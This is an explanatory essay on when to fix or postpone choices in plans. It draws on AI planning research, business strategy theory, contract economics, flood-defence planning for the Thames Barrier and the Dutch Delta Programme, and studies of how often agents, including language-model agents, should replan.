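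The upper bound is the cost of the best route from the worst starting point. A roundabout cab ride might cost $200, but it doesn't count because the traveler won't choose it. A finite upper bound means the traveler can get there from every starting point, and an infinite lower bound means there is no route from any of them. The traveler can also rule out a different airport without checking a timetable if reaching it would cost at least $60.

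The planner gets bounds for a sequence of steps by adding up the bounds for each step. The summed upper bound is valid only if the second step is sure to work from every situation in which the first might end. Vega-Brown and Roy show that a planner will never throw away the best plan if the bounds are correct and each concrete plan still appears in some refinement when the planner adds detail. In one of their problems, a robot must open a series of doors by pressing switches in the right order. Their method found near-optimal routes in problems with 10¹³ states.

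Planners of this kind are in effect possibilists, because they evaluate a plan by what the agent could do. By that standard, Professor Procrastinate should accept the invitation, because he is able to write the review. We can safely infer "will" from "can" for a robot that searches until it finds the completion and then carries it out. A person with the same guarantee knows only that there is a way to complete the plan.

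### When no completion fits the outline

A rough plan can look sound and still have no workable completion. Suppose the traveler wants to see a friend on Sunday before flying home at three. He plans lunch and then the flight, without thinking about travel times. He later finds that lunch will end at two and that every route from the friend's house to the airport takes two hours. No way of filling the gap will work, so he has to change the outline, perhaps by meeting for breakfast instead.

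The guarantee he lacked is called the "downward refinement property". In *The Downward Refinement Property*, Bacchus and Yang (1991) define it as the guarantee that, if a problem has a concrete solution, the planner can turn every abstract solution into a concrete one without going back to change the outline. The traveler's problem has a concrete solution, since breakfast works, but the planner can't turn the abstract solution "lunch, then the flight" into a concrete one.

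When the property holds, working from an outline can greatly reduce search. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, model a planner that first finds an outline and then solves a "gap" subproblem for each of its steps. Suppose there are three possible actions at every point and the solution is nine steps long. A direct search considers up to 3⁹ = 19,683 sequences. A planner that first looks for a three-step outline considers up to 27, then up to 27 more for each of the three gaps, for a total of 108. If the gaps affect one another so much that the planner has to solve all three together, it may again have to consider 19,683 sequences.

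*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) proves that planners can avoid that problem when the high-level description is a "sound abstraction" of the low-level one. They can then choose separately how to carry out each high-level action, and the choices are guaranteed to fit together. A plan with five high-level actions and ten ways of doing each has 100,000 combinations, but the planner needs to check at most 50 options.

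Real problems often lack the property. In experiments with two planning systems, Abstrips and AbTweak, outlines sped up the search only when most of them could be completed, and sometimes they slowed it down. Bacchus and Yang therefore give each outline a probability of being refinable to the next level of detail. Their paper *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* finds a "phase boundary", a middle range of probabilities in which outlines may not help. When the probability is high, the planner seldom has to backtrack. When it is very low, a bad outline fails almost immediately and wastes little effort. In between, an outline can survive several rounds of added detail before the planner discovers that it cannot work. Bacchus and Yang also found conditions that guarantee the property and that a computer can check quickly. Their program, Highpoint, uses these conditions to produce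 better outlines.

In this model a failed outline wastes only search time, because the planner does not act until the plan is complete. If the traveler finds a problem in the timetable on Saturday, he loses a few minutes, but if he finds it after lunch on Sunday, he misses his flight. Vega-Brown and Roy describe a robot planner by Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez that chooses the high-level steps first and settles the details arbitrarily, on the assumption that it can undo whatever goes wrong. This is reasonable when the robot can reverse its actions, for example by putting a box back. Someone who has to act on an unfinished plan should check that it has a workable completion before taking any step she cannot undo.

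## Which choices should be fixed first, and which left open?

The traveler who planned lunch with a friend before a three o'clock flight could have avoided his mistake by starting from the flight. The journey to the airport took two hours and he needed time to check in, so he had to leave by about eleven and could only meet his friend for breakfast. It was better to start from the flight than to fix lunch first and look for a later flight, because the flight also determined when he had to pack, check out of the hotel and order a cab, while the meal affected almost nothing else.

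In *A Formal Theory of Strategy*, Van den Steen (2013) defines a strategy, in the everyday sense, as "the smallest set of (core) choices to optimally guide the other choices". He arrives at this definition by asking what people mean when they complain that an organization has no strategy. Usually they mean that its actions made sense separately but not together.

An earlier version of the paper, *A Theory of Explicitly Formulated Strategy*, gives the example of a manufacturer that sells a simple standard design to price-sensitive American customers through mass retailers, with outsourced components and minimal service. An engineer who knows this can reject an expensive hinge without asking anyone.

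### One strategist and many choices

In Van den Steen's model, a different person makes each of the choices in a project. The project earns

Π = Σ αₖ Iₖ + Σ γₖₗ Iₖₗ,

where Iₖ is 1 if choice k is right by itself and 0 if it isn't, and Iₖₗ is 1 if choices k and l fit together and 0 if they don't. The weights α and γ measure how much each of these matters.

A strategist first investigates as many questions as she likes, though investigating uses resources, and then announces some choices, which don't bind anyone. Each person then learns which options are right for her own choice and which would fit with certain other choices, and decides without seeing what the others have decided. There are so many options that two choices almost never fit by chance.

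Suppose a furniture maker has to choose its target customers, product design, sales channel and currency hedging, with a different person making each choice. Each choice is worth 1 if it is right by itself. The designer and the sales manager are also responsible for making their choices fit the target customers, and each fit is worth 3. Without a strategist, all four people choose what looks best by itself, and the firm earns 4. If a strategist finds the right customers and announces them, the designer and the sales manager each give up 1 to gain 3, and the firm earns 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8. Announcing the design or the hedging policy would achieve nothing, because nobody has to adapt to either.

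Van den Steen also works through an example with 1,000 choices that all interact equally. Each choice is worth 1 by itself, each fit is worth 5, and everyone's information is perfect. Without a strategy the project earns 1,000. If everyone cares about the project as a whole, the strategist needs to investigate and announce only one choice. The other 999 people adapt to it, and the project earns 1 + 999 × 5 = 4,996, the most it can.

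If people care only about their own tasks, the strategist usually needs six or seven announcements to get the same result, or four or five when there are 100 choices. Only one of the two people involved in each fit is responsible for it, so the other has no reason to adapt. If a coin toss decides who is responsible, one announcement guides about half the others, a second guides about half of those who remain, and so on. Six announcements picked at random would miss about 16 people out of 1,000, and a careful strategist can do better. These figures assume that investigating takes no resources. When it does, the best strategy is even shorter, and its result falls somewhat below the maximum.

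The example favors short strategies because every choice is connected to every other and each person knows exactly which of her options fits the one announced. A project of 100 unconnected groups of ten would need at least one announcement per group.

### What makes a choice worth fixing early

Van den Steen calls a choice strategic to the degree that the best strategist would be likely to investigate or announce it. By this standard, a choice can be very important without being a core choice. Van den Steen's example is an airline's decision on hedging fuel, which can determine whether the airline makes a profit but follows from other decisions about cash flow. Similarly, even if hedging were worth 50 to the furniture maker, it would not guide anyone's other decisions. A university department likewise gains nothing from a joint research strategy unless its members' work interacts, for instance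 through hiring or shared projects.

A choice is more likely to be a core choice when it has more and stronger interactions with other choices, and when another core choice doesn't already guide the same people. "Be low-cost" therefore comes before "use energy-saving lamps in the store". The second condition explains why a company's strategy often contains one or two choices for marketing, one or two for production, and so on.

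Core choices should also be unlikely to change. Suppose the furniture maker has a 20 percent chance of switching customers before the product is ready. Adapting to the announced customers is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to the designer, still more than 1, and the firm expects 6.8 in total. If the chance of a switch were above two thirds, nobody would adapt. Van den Steen concludes that firms in fast-changing markets should build their strategies around things they control, such as their own skills, and that start-ups should have shorter strategies because few of their choices will last.

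The strategist could make the customer choice last by binding the firm to it. The design and the channel would then be sure to fit, but the firm would run the same 20 percent risk of being stuck with the wrong customers. It would expect 0.8 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 7.8, which is more than the 6.8 it would expect if left free but less than the 8 it would earn if the right customers never changed. A naturally stable choice is therefore a better guide than one the firm has to be bound to. Binding can even be worse than leaving the firm free, since if having the right customers were worth 10 by itself instead of 1, binding would bring 15 and leaving it free 15.8.

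### Irreversible choices

It seems natural to fix the irreversible choices first, and Pankaj Ghemawat argued in a 1991 book that managers should treat these as strategic. Van den Steen agrees that irreversibility makes a strategy more valuable. If everyone at the furniture maker could see the others' choices and revise her own, the designer and the sales manager would adapt to the customers afterwards, and the firm would earn 8 without a strategy. If the factory's tooling made the design irreversible, only the sales manager could adapt. The firm would then earn 6 without a strategy, so announcing the customers beforehand would be worth 2.

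But the irreversible choice in this example is the design, and the choice to announce is still which customers to serve. Van den Steen gives the example of the American brewer Coors, which had to decide around 1985 whether to build a large brewery on the East Coast. The brewery made sense only if Coors meant to sell nationwide. Building it was irreversible, but the choice of whether to sell regionally or nationally should have guided that decision.

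This is compatible with the argument for postponing irreversible choices. Coors could decide where it wanted to sell, and use that decision to guide its advertising and distribution, before signing a contract for a building.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A choice is more worth announcing when people are uncertain about it before anyone investigates. If everyone at the furniture maker could already guess the target customers, the designer would adapt without being told. For this reason, Van den Steen thinks that "maximize shareholder value" gives no guidance. Deciding *not* to do something attractive, such as offering high quality, is often a core choice because people would otherwise have assumed that the company would do it.

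Uncertainty that remains after the investigation has the opposite effect. If the designer and the sales manager each had only a 50 percent chance of working out what the announced customers want, adapting would be worth 1.5 instead of 3, and the firm would expect 5 instead of 8.

Uncertainty about what other people will do matters most here. Suppose the strategist cannot investigate anything, picks a group of customers blindly and binds the firm to it. These are almost certainly not the best customers, but the firm still earns 7 because the design and the channel fit them. Finding the best customers would add only 1 more. Van den Steen calls such a choice a "strategy bet", and thinks it explains why managers of high-tech firms so often talk about bets. The bet has to be binding, because the person who chooses the customers answers only for that choice and would otherwise switch as soon as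 she learned of a better group.

Such a bet is worthwhile only when making the choices fit together matters more than making the right ones. If the right customers were worth 10 by themselves, the firm would still earn 7 by choosing blindly, but it would earn 13 with no strategy.

### Where the model stops

In Van den Steen's model, the strategist announces her choices once and doesn't revise them, and he acknowledges that this leaves out a lot. He gives one small example with revision. A product's design can follow either the firm's marketing or its production methods. The strategist starts with marketing, has the design follow it, and switches to production if marketing fails. If the firm had to make a large investment in the design that it couldn't reuse, it might do better to choose production at the start and stay with it. He conjectures, without proof, that in richer settings some core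 choices would persist while others adapted.

The strategist also knows from the start how much every choice and every fit matters, and only has to find out which options are right. But someone new to the furniture business might not realize that the channel depends on the customers, and so could not recognize the core choice.

The definition in the published version of *A Formal Theory of Strategy* covers choices that "guide (or force)" others. The wider wording fits competitors, who do not want to be guided. For example, a firm that expands its capacity may force a rival to delay its own expansion. *The Strategy in Competitive Interactions* develops this case and explores why quantity decisions might be more strategic than price decisions.

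### Fixing some choices and searching for the rest

Van den Steen's designer knows which designs suit the announced customers. Real designers often have to find out by trial and error, and they can get stuck. Suppose a simple design sold in discount stores earns 10, a luxury design sold in boutiques earns 8, and either mismatch earns 3. A firm that sells luxury furniture in boutiques and changes one thing at a time will never reach 10, because either change alone lowers its earnings to 3. If its managers fix the simple design in advance, the firm has only the channel left to change and soon finds that discount stores earn more.

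Ghemawat and Levinthal (2008), in *Choice Interactions and Business Strategy*, simulated this process with an extension of the NK model. That model has N choices, and the payoff from each also depends on K of the others. They set some choices at their best values in advance, left the rest to a limited search, and measured how close the result came to the best possible one. According to Van den Steen's summary, this worked quite well even when the choices interacted in complicated ways, and it worked better when the preset choices were central than when they were random. For example, if one choice out of ten determines what suits the other nine, a manager who fixes one at random has only a 10 percent chance of picking it.

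Ghemawat and Levinthal distinguish choices that are influential, dependent or autonomous. At the furniture maker, the choice of customers is influential, the choices of design and channel are dependent, and the choice of hedging is autonomous. The distinction matters because a choice connected to many others can still be a poor one to fix first if it depends on them but doesn't influence them.

It is generous to assume that the early choices are set at their best values, since a manager who has to pay for information will often settle for less. Ghemawat and Levinthal also examined how far later adjustments can make up for a bad early choice. In the furniture example, a manager who wrongly fixes the luxury design can still earn 8 by moving to boutiques. That recovers 5 of the 7 units that separate a mismatch from the best result, but no change of channel can recover the rest. *Organizing to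 Strategize in the Face of Interactions* examines the related danger that a firm whose choices interact will commit to a strategy too early.

### Fixed, conditional or left to discretion

A planner can also settle a matter conditionally. In *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, Battigalli and Maggi (2002) ask when people will write conditional terms into a contract, given that describing events and actions is costly. A contract can be incomplete because of *rigidity*, where someone's duties don't vary enough with circumstances, *discretion*, where the contract doesn't describe those duties in enough detail, or both.

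A simplified example shows how the choice depends on the stakes, the uncertainty and the cost of description. Suppose each event or action costs 1 to describe. A rigid clause describes only the usual action, so it costs 1. A conditional clause describes an event and two actions, so it costs 3, and it always leads to the right action. If the contract leaves the matter open, the other party does the right thing half the time.

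| Value of the right action | Chance that the usual action is right | Discretion | Rigid clause | Conditional clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.0 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 90% | 5.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 60% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

A trivial matter isn't worth describing. A more valuable one is worth a rigid clause if circumstances rarely change, and a conditional clause if they often do. When the stakes are high enough, a conditional clause is better even for a predictable matter. For example, at a value of 40 and a 90 percent chance, the conditional clause yields 37 and the rigid one 35. If each description cost 2 instead of 1, the conditional clause in the last row would yield only 4, and discretion would be best.

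Discretion is more valuable when the other party is better informed or shares the writer's aims. If she did the right thing 80 percent of the time, leaving the matter open would also be best in the last row. But discretion has drawbacks besides her mistakes. *Flexible contracts* finds that delegating a decision to a better-informed agent becomes less profitable, relative to a rigid contract, as the agent's risk aversion increases.

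In a lasting relationship, people can also write part of the contract later. *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) studies parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can either plan for an event in advance or make a new agreement when it happens. Suppose monthly deliveries over two years normally go to a warehouse but sometimes have to go elsewhere. A new contract every month would cost 24 in total, and a conditional clause costs 3 once. A fixed instruction costs 1, plus 1 for every exception the parties have to write. They should write the conditional clause if they expect more than two exceptions, and otherwise write the fixed instruction and deal with each exception when it comes up.

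Some gaps would remain even if detailed contracts cost very little to write. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2023), in *Optimally Coarse Contracts*, consider a principal who chooses how finely to specify an agent's action from a continuous range. The best contract names only a finite number of actions, however small the cost of adding detail. This holds under a condition on the costs that is met when they come from the difficulty of telling actions apart. A cleaning contract might distinguish a standard clean from a deep clean and ignore the degrees in between.

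### Naming who will decide

A plan can leave a choice open and still settle who will make it. In Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's *Satisficing Contracts*, two partners know that one of two situations will arise after they invest, and that in one of them they will have to choose between a safe action and a risky one. They can choose among five contracts. Two fix the action now, two give one partner or the other the right to choose it later, and one requires both partners to agree on it later.

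Naming the person who will decide lets the partners start sooner, but how much they lose later depends on whether they share what they work out. Suppose one partner has a 50 percent chance of finding the answer in any period and the other has a 20 percent chance. If they share, their combined chance is 60 percent (1 − 0.5 × 0.8). With the same discounting as in the restaurant example, the delay then reduces the value of the decision by about 6 percent. If they don't share, the reduction is about 9 percent when the quicker partner decides and 29 percent when the slower one does.

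Partners whose aims conflict write more complete contracts, but Bolton and Faure-Grimaud note that these need not be more detailed. The partners may spell out what to do in each situation, or agree on a coarser rule that leaves them nothing to decide.

Bolton and Faure-Grimaud contrast this explanation of gaps with an older one, that contracts are incomplete because courts cannot enforce certain terms. They cite a study by Steven Kaplan, Frederic Martel and Per Strömberg of venture capital contracts in more than twenty countries outside the United States. The contracts differed between countries, but the more experienced investors wrote American-style ones whatever the local law. This suggests that these investors had learned which matters to settle in advance, but it doesn't show that the others wrote different contracts because they lacked time to think.

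### Postponing every choice that nothing forces

Designers of artificial planners have often followed a rule called "least commitment", which seems to contradict Van den Steen's. The planner leaves every choice open until some constraint forces it. The approach goes back to NOAH, a program that Earl Sacerdoti built in the 1970s. NOAH searched through unfinished plans and added to them, instead of working through one complete sequence of actions after another.

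In a standard test problem, blocks A and B stand on a table and block C sits on top of A. The planner has to get A onto B and B onto C, moving one block at a time, and it can't move a block that has another on top. A least-commitment planner first notes that it needs the steps "put B on C" and "put A on B", and leaves their order open. It then finds that B can't move once A is on top of it, so it must put B on C first. A can't move while C is on top of it, so the planner adds the step "put C on the table". This step has to come before B goes onto C, because C can't move after that. Constraints have now determined the complete order of the steps.

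A planner that finished "A on B" before working on any other goal would clear C away, put A on B, and then have to take A off again to move B. Leaving the order open can also greatly reduce search. Ten steps have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a plan that lists the steps without an order covers all of them. A planner can also leave the choice of objects open, for example by deciding to put B on C without deciding where B will come from.

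Postponing doesn't always save effort, though. In *Commitment Strategies in Planning*, Minton and colleagues compared a planner that ordered its steps only when they interfered with each other with one that always kept them in a complete order, and showed that the first can be more efficient but isn't always. With a complete order, a planner can work out exactly what the world will look like at each step, which can help it choose the next action. Without one, it has to check whether each new step could undo the work of any other.

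### When each rule is right

Least commitment suits a planner that can see all the constraints itself and doesn't act until the plan is finished. Such a planner is like a furniture firm where everyone can see and revise everything. If one person made all four of the firm's choices at the end, with all the information, she would earn 8 without announcing anything.

The rule of least commitment fails when four people have to decide separately. No constraint forces the choice of customers, because some design and some channel will suit any group the firm picks. A firm that followed the rule strictly would therefore leave the customers open and earn 4. Somebody has to choose the customers early because the others need that decision.

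Announcing the customers now, with a 20 percent chance that they will change, brings the firm 6.8. If the firm can bring everyone together later, waiting until everything is known and then deciding together brings 8, so it should wait if the delay and the meetings cost less than 1.2.

Van den Steen's strategist needed only one announcement when objectives were shared, as they are for a person planning alone. But that person usually acts in stages, like the firm. Someone planning a summer trip may ask for time off in March, buy a flight in April and book a hotel in May. All three depend on the dates, so she should settle the dates first, even if no deadline forces her to. The order of her museum visits affects nothing else, so she can leave it open until she is there, unless a museum requires a reservation.

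## When should a gap be filled, and how often should the plan be reopened?

A traveler who leaves her museum visits open still has to know the deadline for each choice. If a museum usually sells out three days ahead, she has to decide by three days before her visit. Planners set deadlines for much larger decisions in the same way. They choose something to measure, work out the value at which the current arrangement will stop being good enough, and count back from the date they expect to reach that value by the time it takes to put the next step in place.

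Suppose a coastal city will need a flood barrier once the sea has risen 60 cm. The sea rises 8 mm a year and a barrier takes 25 years to build, so the sea will rise 20 cm during construction. The city therefore has to make its decision about the barrier at 40 cm of rise, 50 years after the sea starts rising. Deciding earlier means giving up years of information about the climate and other kinds of defense, while deciding later means spending some years unprotected.

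The 40 cm figure depends on how fast the sea rises. At 12 mm a year, the sea would rise 30 cm during construction, so the city would have to decide at 30 cm. If it still waited for 40 cm, the sea would reach 60 cm less than 17 years later, leaving the city without a barrier for more than eight years. The city therefore has to track the speed of the rise as well as the level. Sea level also varies from year to year. If officials need five years of measurements before they trust a reading, they should start paying attention at 36 cm.

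The city can also postpone the main decision by doing some of the work early. If surveys, design and permits take ten of the 25 years, finishing them first leaves only 15 years of construction, and the city can wait to decide until the rise reaches 48 cm. This gives it ten more years to learn, but it has to pay for a design it may never use.

### Signposts and tipping points

*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) developed this reasoning for the Delta Programme, which prepares the Netherlands for floods and water shortages. It calls the thing to watch a "signpost", and the conditions under which an action no longer meets its objectives an "adaptation tipping point". A "decision node" is the latest moment at which planners can start the next action and still have it working in time. In the example, the signpost is the sea level,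 the tipping point is 60 cm and the decision node comes at 40 cm.

Their method belongs to a family called adaptive pathways planning. The planners map the possible sequences of actions, often in the style of a subway map, with transfer points where they could switch lines. Each action has its own lead time, so one tipping point can have several decision nodes. Suppose the city could raise its existing walls instead of building a barrier, and that this would take ten years. It could put off that decision until 52 cm. But if it does nothing at 40 cm, it will be too late to have the barrier in time, and raising the walls will be the only option left.

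A good signpost shows a change early and convinces the people who have to act, but these aims can conflict. Haasnoot and colleagues expect measures of outside conditions, such as sea level, to give earlier and clearer signals than measures of performance, such as flood damage, which also depend on many other things. But officials may find flood damage more convincing because it relates directly to their objectives. The Dutch planners use both kinds of measure and look for versions of each that reveal a trend sooner. For example, the alarm for closing a storm barrier goes off more often than the barrier closes, so a count of alarms is likely to show a change first.

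Planners also need to check whether their assumptions still hold. The Dutch plan assumes that the Rhine can bring at most 18,000 cubic meters of water a second into the country, because at higher flows the river would flood in Germany first. If Germany built higher dikes, that assumption could become false even if the climate didn't change.

Ten experts now watch for such signals for the Delta Programme. Some people involved thought this was unnecessary, since the programme already reviewed its plans every six years. When signs appeared that the sea might rise faster than the scenarios assumed, the programme commissioned more research and left the plan as it was. That is a reasonable response to a weak signal, provided the research finishes before the decision node.

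Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, reviewed 238 papers on the approach. Of these, 167 contained a case study, and 68 of the case studies involved stakeholders. The review also cites a study of 61 coastal regions that found some evidence of pathways-like planning in only eight, mostly rich ones. These figures don't measure whether planners who use the method make decisions at better times. Judging that would require a plan that has been running long enough to approach a major decision, as London's has.

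### The Thames Barrier's moving deadline

The Thames Barrier opened in 1984, and the plan for what comes after it, Thames Estuary 2100, dates from 2012. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), a review of the plan's first five years, the plan assumes that the sea will rise 90 cm by 2100 but can be adapted to a rise of up to 2.7 meters. The plan lists ten indicators to monitor, which help the agency judge whether to act earlier or later than planned.

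The first full review brought several dates forward. The Environment Agency moved the deadline for choosing a successor to the barrier from 2050 to 2040, to allow enough time for planning and approval before construction (*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*). The successor has to be working by 2070. It also moved the deadline for raising the river walls upstream from 2065 to 2050.

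In 2012 the agency had favored either upgrading the present barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 the costs and benefits of all the options had moved closer together, so the agency kept every option open, including flood storage and a barrier at Gravesend Reach, and promised to reassess them by 2030. It had reopened the timetable, which the plan had settled, but left the choice of a successor as a gap.

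In August 2026 the agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to its Thames Estuary 2100 pages. The same month, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one could take 30 years to build. The official deadline for a decision, 2040, is 30 years before 2070. Replacing the barrier by 2060 would move that deadline to 2030, and replacing it by 2050 would move it to 2020. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, infers that ministers may have to decide imminently. If they decided in 2026 and construction took 30 years, the new barrier would open in 2056.

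The officials are concerned about wear because the gates close more often than anyone expected. Brand and Haigh put the limit at an average of 50 closures a year, beyond which engineers would not have enough time for maintenance. The *Financial Times* expects closures to reach 50 a year by 2035. The barrier may wear out before the sea becomes too high for it, so a planner who watched only the water level could miss the problem.

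The Thames Barrier already closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, when tidal surges coincided with high river flows. One winter does not establish an average, but the hydrologist Hannah Cloke calls it a wake-up call in PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* and would feel more comfortable with a decision before 2040.

London could also gain time by raising the walls upstream, which would let the Environment Agency allow higher tides up the river and close the gates less often. Rosanes reports that some people in the agency doubt this is feasible, because it would have to involve so many landowners.

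Cloke says the original Thames Barrier took 31 years from the North Sea flood of 1953. The Greenwich Wire dates the start of work at the site to 1974, so about two thirds of that time passed before construction. Surveys and preliminary designs for several options, done before a decision, could shorten the delay after it and would use only a small part of a budget that may now exceed £20 billion.

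### Branches, sequels and decision points

US Army planners apply the same reasoning over hours or days. The Army's manual *The Operations Process* (2019) uses "branch" for a contingency option built into the main plan that lets a commander change the mission or direction of movement if an anticipated event occurs. A "sequel" is the operation that follows the current one and depends on its outcome. A "decision point" is a point in space and time at which the commander expects to make a key decision about a course of action.

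Suppose a column is driving toward a bridge, and its plan has a branch that sends it to a ford farther south if the enemy has destroyed the bridge. The road to the ford leaves the main road two hours before the bridge, so that junction is the decision point. If the scouts' report takes an hour to arrive, they must inspect the bridge at least an hour before the column reaches the junction. The staff can settle in advance what the scouts need to find out, who will receive the report, and when it would come too late to be useful. They may also prepare two sequels, one in which the force pursues a retreating enemy and another in which it digs in on the far bank.

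Even a well-prepared decision point may leave the commander with a real choice. The scouts might report that the bridge is damaged but may still carry light vehicles. The staff have made sure that the commander has the relevant facts in time to decide, but the commander still has to weigh them.

The Army distinguishes "execution decisions", which carry out something the order provided for, from "adjustment decisions", which change the order because of something it did not provide for. Turning toward the ford because the bridge is down is an execution decision. If the enemy has left the region and there is no longer a reason to cross the river, the commander needs to make an adjustment decision. No point on the map was marked in advance for that decision, so the commander has to notice that the plan needs to be reconsidered.

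### How often to look again

Bratman, Israel and Pollack's design for an artificial agent did not specify how easily the agent should reopen its plans. In 1990 Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent pushes tiles into holes while tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simpler version in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). Their agent scored points by reaching holes before they vanished, and they measured its score as a fraction of the highest possible score.

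"Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents" (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) reports experiments in a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes before they disappear. The experiments varied how fast the world changed, how long the agent took to plan, and how many steps it carried out before reconsidering. A "bold" agent finished its current plan before making another, while a "cautious" one reconsidered after every step. In a slowly changing world, the bold agent did better because the cautious one wasted time confirming that its plan was still good. When the world changed fast and planning was quick, the cautious agent did better because it noticed new holes and stopped heading for ones that had gone. Longer planning times favored the bold agent.

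A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose making a plan takes as long as carrying out two steps, and each step has some chance of making the rest of the plan useless. The agent does not notice until its next scheduled review. The table gives the share of time the agent spends on useful steps.

| When the agent makes a new plan | 1% chance of change per step | 20% chance of change per step |
|---|---|---|
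| After every step | 33% | 33% |
| Every 4 steps | 66% | 49% |
| Every 20 steps | 83% | 22% |
| Every 50 steps | 76% | 10% |
| As soon as the plan fails | 98% | 71% |

The agent should review its plan about every 20 steps in the slow world and about every four steps in the fast one. If planning took only a tenth of a step, an agent that planned after every step would spend 91 percent of its time usefully in either world.

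The last row is for an agent that notices immediately and without effort when its plan has failed. An alarm like this is better than any fixed schedule. Kinny and Georgeff also found that a committed agent did better if it reconsidered when its target hole disappeared. An agent in Tileworld can see immediately that a hole has gone, but planners in London need years of records to tell a trend from a bad winter. Regular reviews are more useful when alarms are slow or unreliable, which is a reason for the Thames plan to have both indicators and a schedule.

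### Replanning after every surprise

A planner can work without contingency plans by following one course of action until it detects something unexpected, then planning again from its current state. FF-Replan, a program by Sungwook Yoon, Alan Fern and Robert Givan, works this way. It relies on FF, a fast planner for problems in which every action has only one possible result, so it must first remove the uncertainty from the problem.

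One version of the program keeps only the most likely result of each action. Suppose a worn key opens a lock on 30 percent of attempts. This version treats the key as never working, so it never plans to go through the door. Another version treats each possible result as a separate action the planner can choose. It plans to open the lock by turning the key, and if the lock stays shut, it makes the same plan again. On average, it gets through after about three attempts.

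FF-Replan won the first international competition in probabilistic planning in 2004, ahead of programs that reasoned about the probabilities. Its designers reported in 2007 that it also did best on the problems from the 2006 competition, although they had not officially entered it. Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux replied in *Probabilistic Planning vs. Replanning* (2007) that many of the competition problems were easy for a replanner because it could recover from bad luck. They also described problems with dead ends, where a replanner could not recover.

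In a simplified version of one of these problems, a driver can take a short road with four stages or a long road with eight. Each stage has a 50 percent chance of causing a flat tire. The long road always succeeds because it has a spare at every stop. The short road has no spares, so the driver must avoid a flat on the first three stages, which has a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. A flat on the last stage does no harm, since the driver has already arrived. A replanner that plans as if flats never happen chooses the short road because it has fewer steps, and if a flat then strands the driver, no new plan can reach the destination.

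The version of FF-Replan that plans as if it could choose the outcome of each action makes the same mistake. An "angelic" planner can count on the best completion of a rough plan because it selects that completion itself, but it has no control over chance events such as a flat tire.

Later planners kept much of the speed of replanning while looking further ahead. In 2008 Yoon and colleagues had a planner sample many random futures, solve each one as if it were certain, and choose the first action with the best average result. In the tire problem, the short road would succeed in about one sampled future in eight, and the long road in all of them.

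RFF, the program that won the 2008 probabilistic planning competition, starts with a simple plan and adds responses to possible surprises until the chance of meeting one the plan doesn't cover falls below a chosen limit. If a plan has ten steps, each with a 5 percent chance of a surprise, the chance of at least one surprise is about 40 percent. If the planner prepares for the most common surprises, so that each step has only a 1 percent chance of one the plan doesn't cover, it will have to replan about 10 percent of the time.

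Planners should decide which surprises to prepare for by considering how hard each would be to handle when it happens, as well as how likely it is. A cook can deal with a common spill when it happens, but someone driving across a desert should carry a spare tire even if flats are rare, because there will be no way to get one later. For the same reason, putting off a flood barrier is riskier than putting off a museum booking.

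### How often should a language model plan?

An agent built on a large language model can write out a plan before it acts, and a widely used method called ReAct has it reason in this way before every action. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, tested whether that is too often. They start from the principle that an agent should make a new plan only if the expected improvement exceeds

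C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

These terms stand for the computation spent on writing the plan, the time it takes, and the harm done by changing course too often. In this model, the harm equals k × f × (1 − Q), where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. At the same frequency, an agent with a plan quality of 0.5 would suffer five times as much of this harm as one with a quality of 0.9.

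The first experiment used Llama-3.3-70B without further training. The model played 100 rounds of each of two games. In one, it had to find its way through a network while seeing only what was nearby. In the other, Crafter, it had to gather materials and survive in a small world inspired by Minecraft. Some agents never planned, some planned before every action, and others planned every two, four, eight or more steps. In both games, the agents that planned at intermediate frequencies did best. The same general pattern appeared with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in a third game, TextWorld, though the best frequency varied.

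Constant replanning can do harm even when the environment pauses during planning, as it does in these games. The agents that planned constantly therefore lost for a different reason than Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents did. In the network game, the agent that planned before every action retraced its steps most often, which suggests that its successive plans conflicted. Paglieri and colleagues add that the growing text may have distracted the model from the most important information.

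In one study, models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan either always or never, so the researchers trained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model to judge for itself when to plan. A 70-billion-parameter model first produced 1,024 records of play in the game Crafter, making a new plan every two to twelve steps. A copy of the small model trained on both the plans and the actions made more progress in the game than a copy trained on the same actions alone.

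The researchers then trained both copies with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing well. The planning agent also received a small penalty for each plan, in proportion to the plan's length. It learned faster than the agent that did not plan and reached difficult objectives more consistently. But when the researchers skipped the first stage of training, which showed the model examples of how to plan, the agent that could plan did worse than the one that could not.

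The trained small model scored 0.387 in Crafter, compared with 0.379 for the untrained large model, and produced 85 percent less text. That comparison mixes the benefits of training with those of choosing when to plan, so comparing the two trained small models gives better evidence that planning itself helped.

Another language model judged that, after reinforcement learning, the agent completed 20 percent of its plans, up from 16 percent, and appropriately replaced 41 percent, up from 35 percent. When a person supplied the written plans, the agent finished the game by collecting diamonds, which it never managed alone.

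The best interval may differ for newer models, since Paglieri and colleagues trained and tested mainly Llama models from 2024. Their formula implies that replanning does less harm as plans get better, but that a model with excellent plans would still waste computation by rewriting them before anything had changed.

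## When is it better to leave no choice for later?

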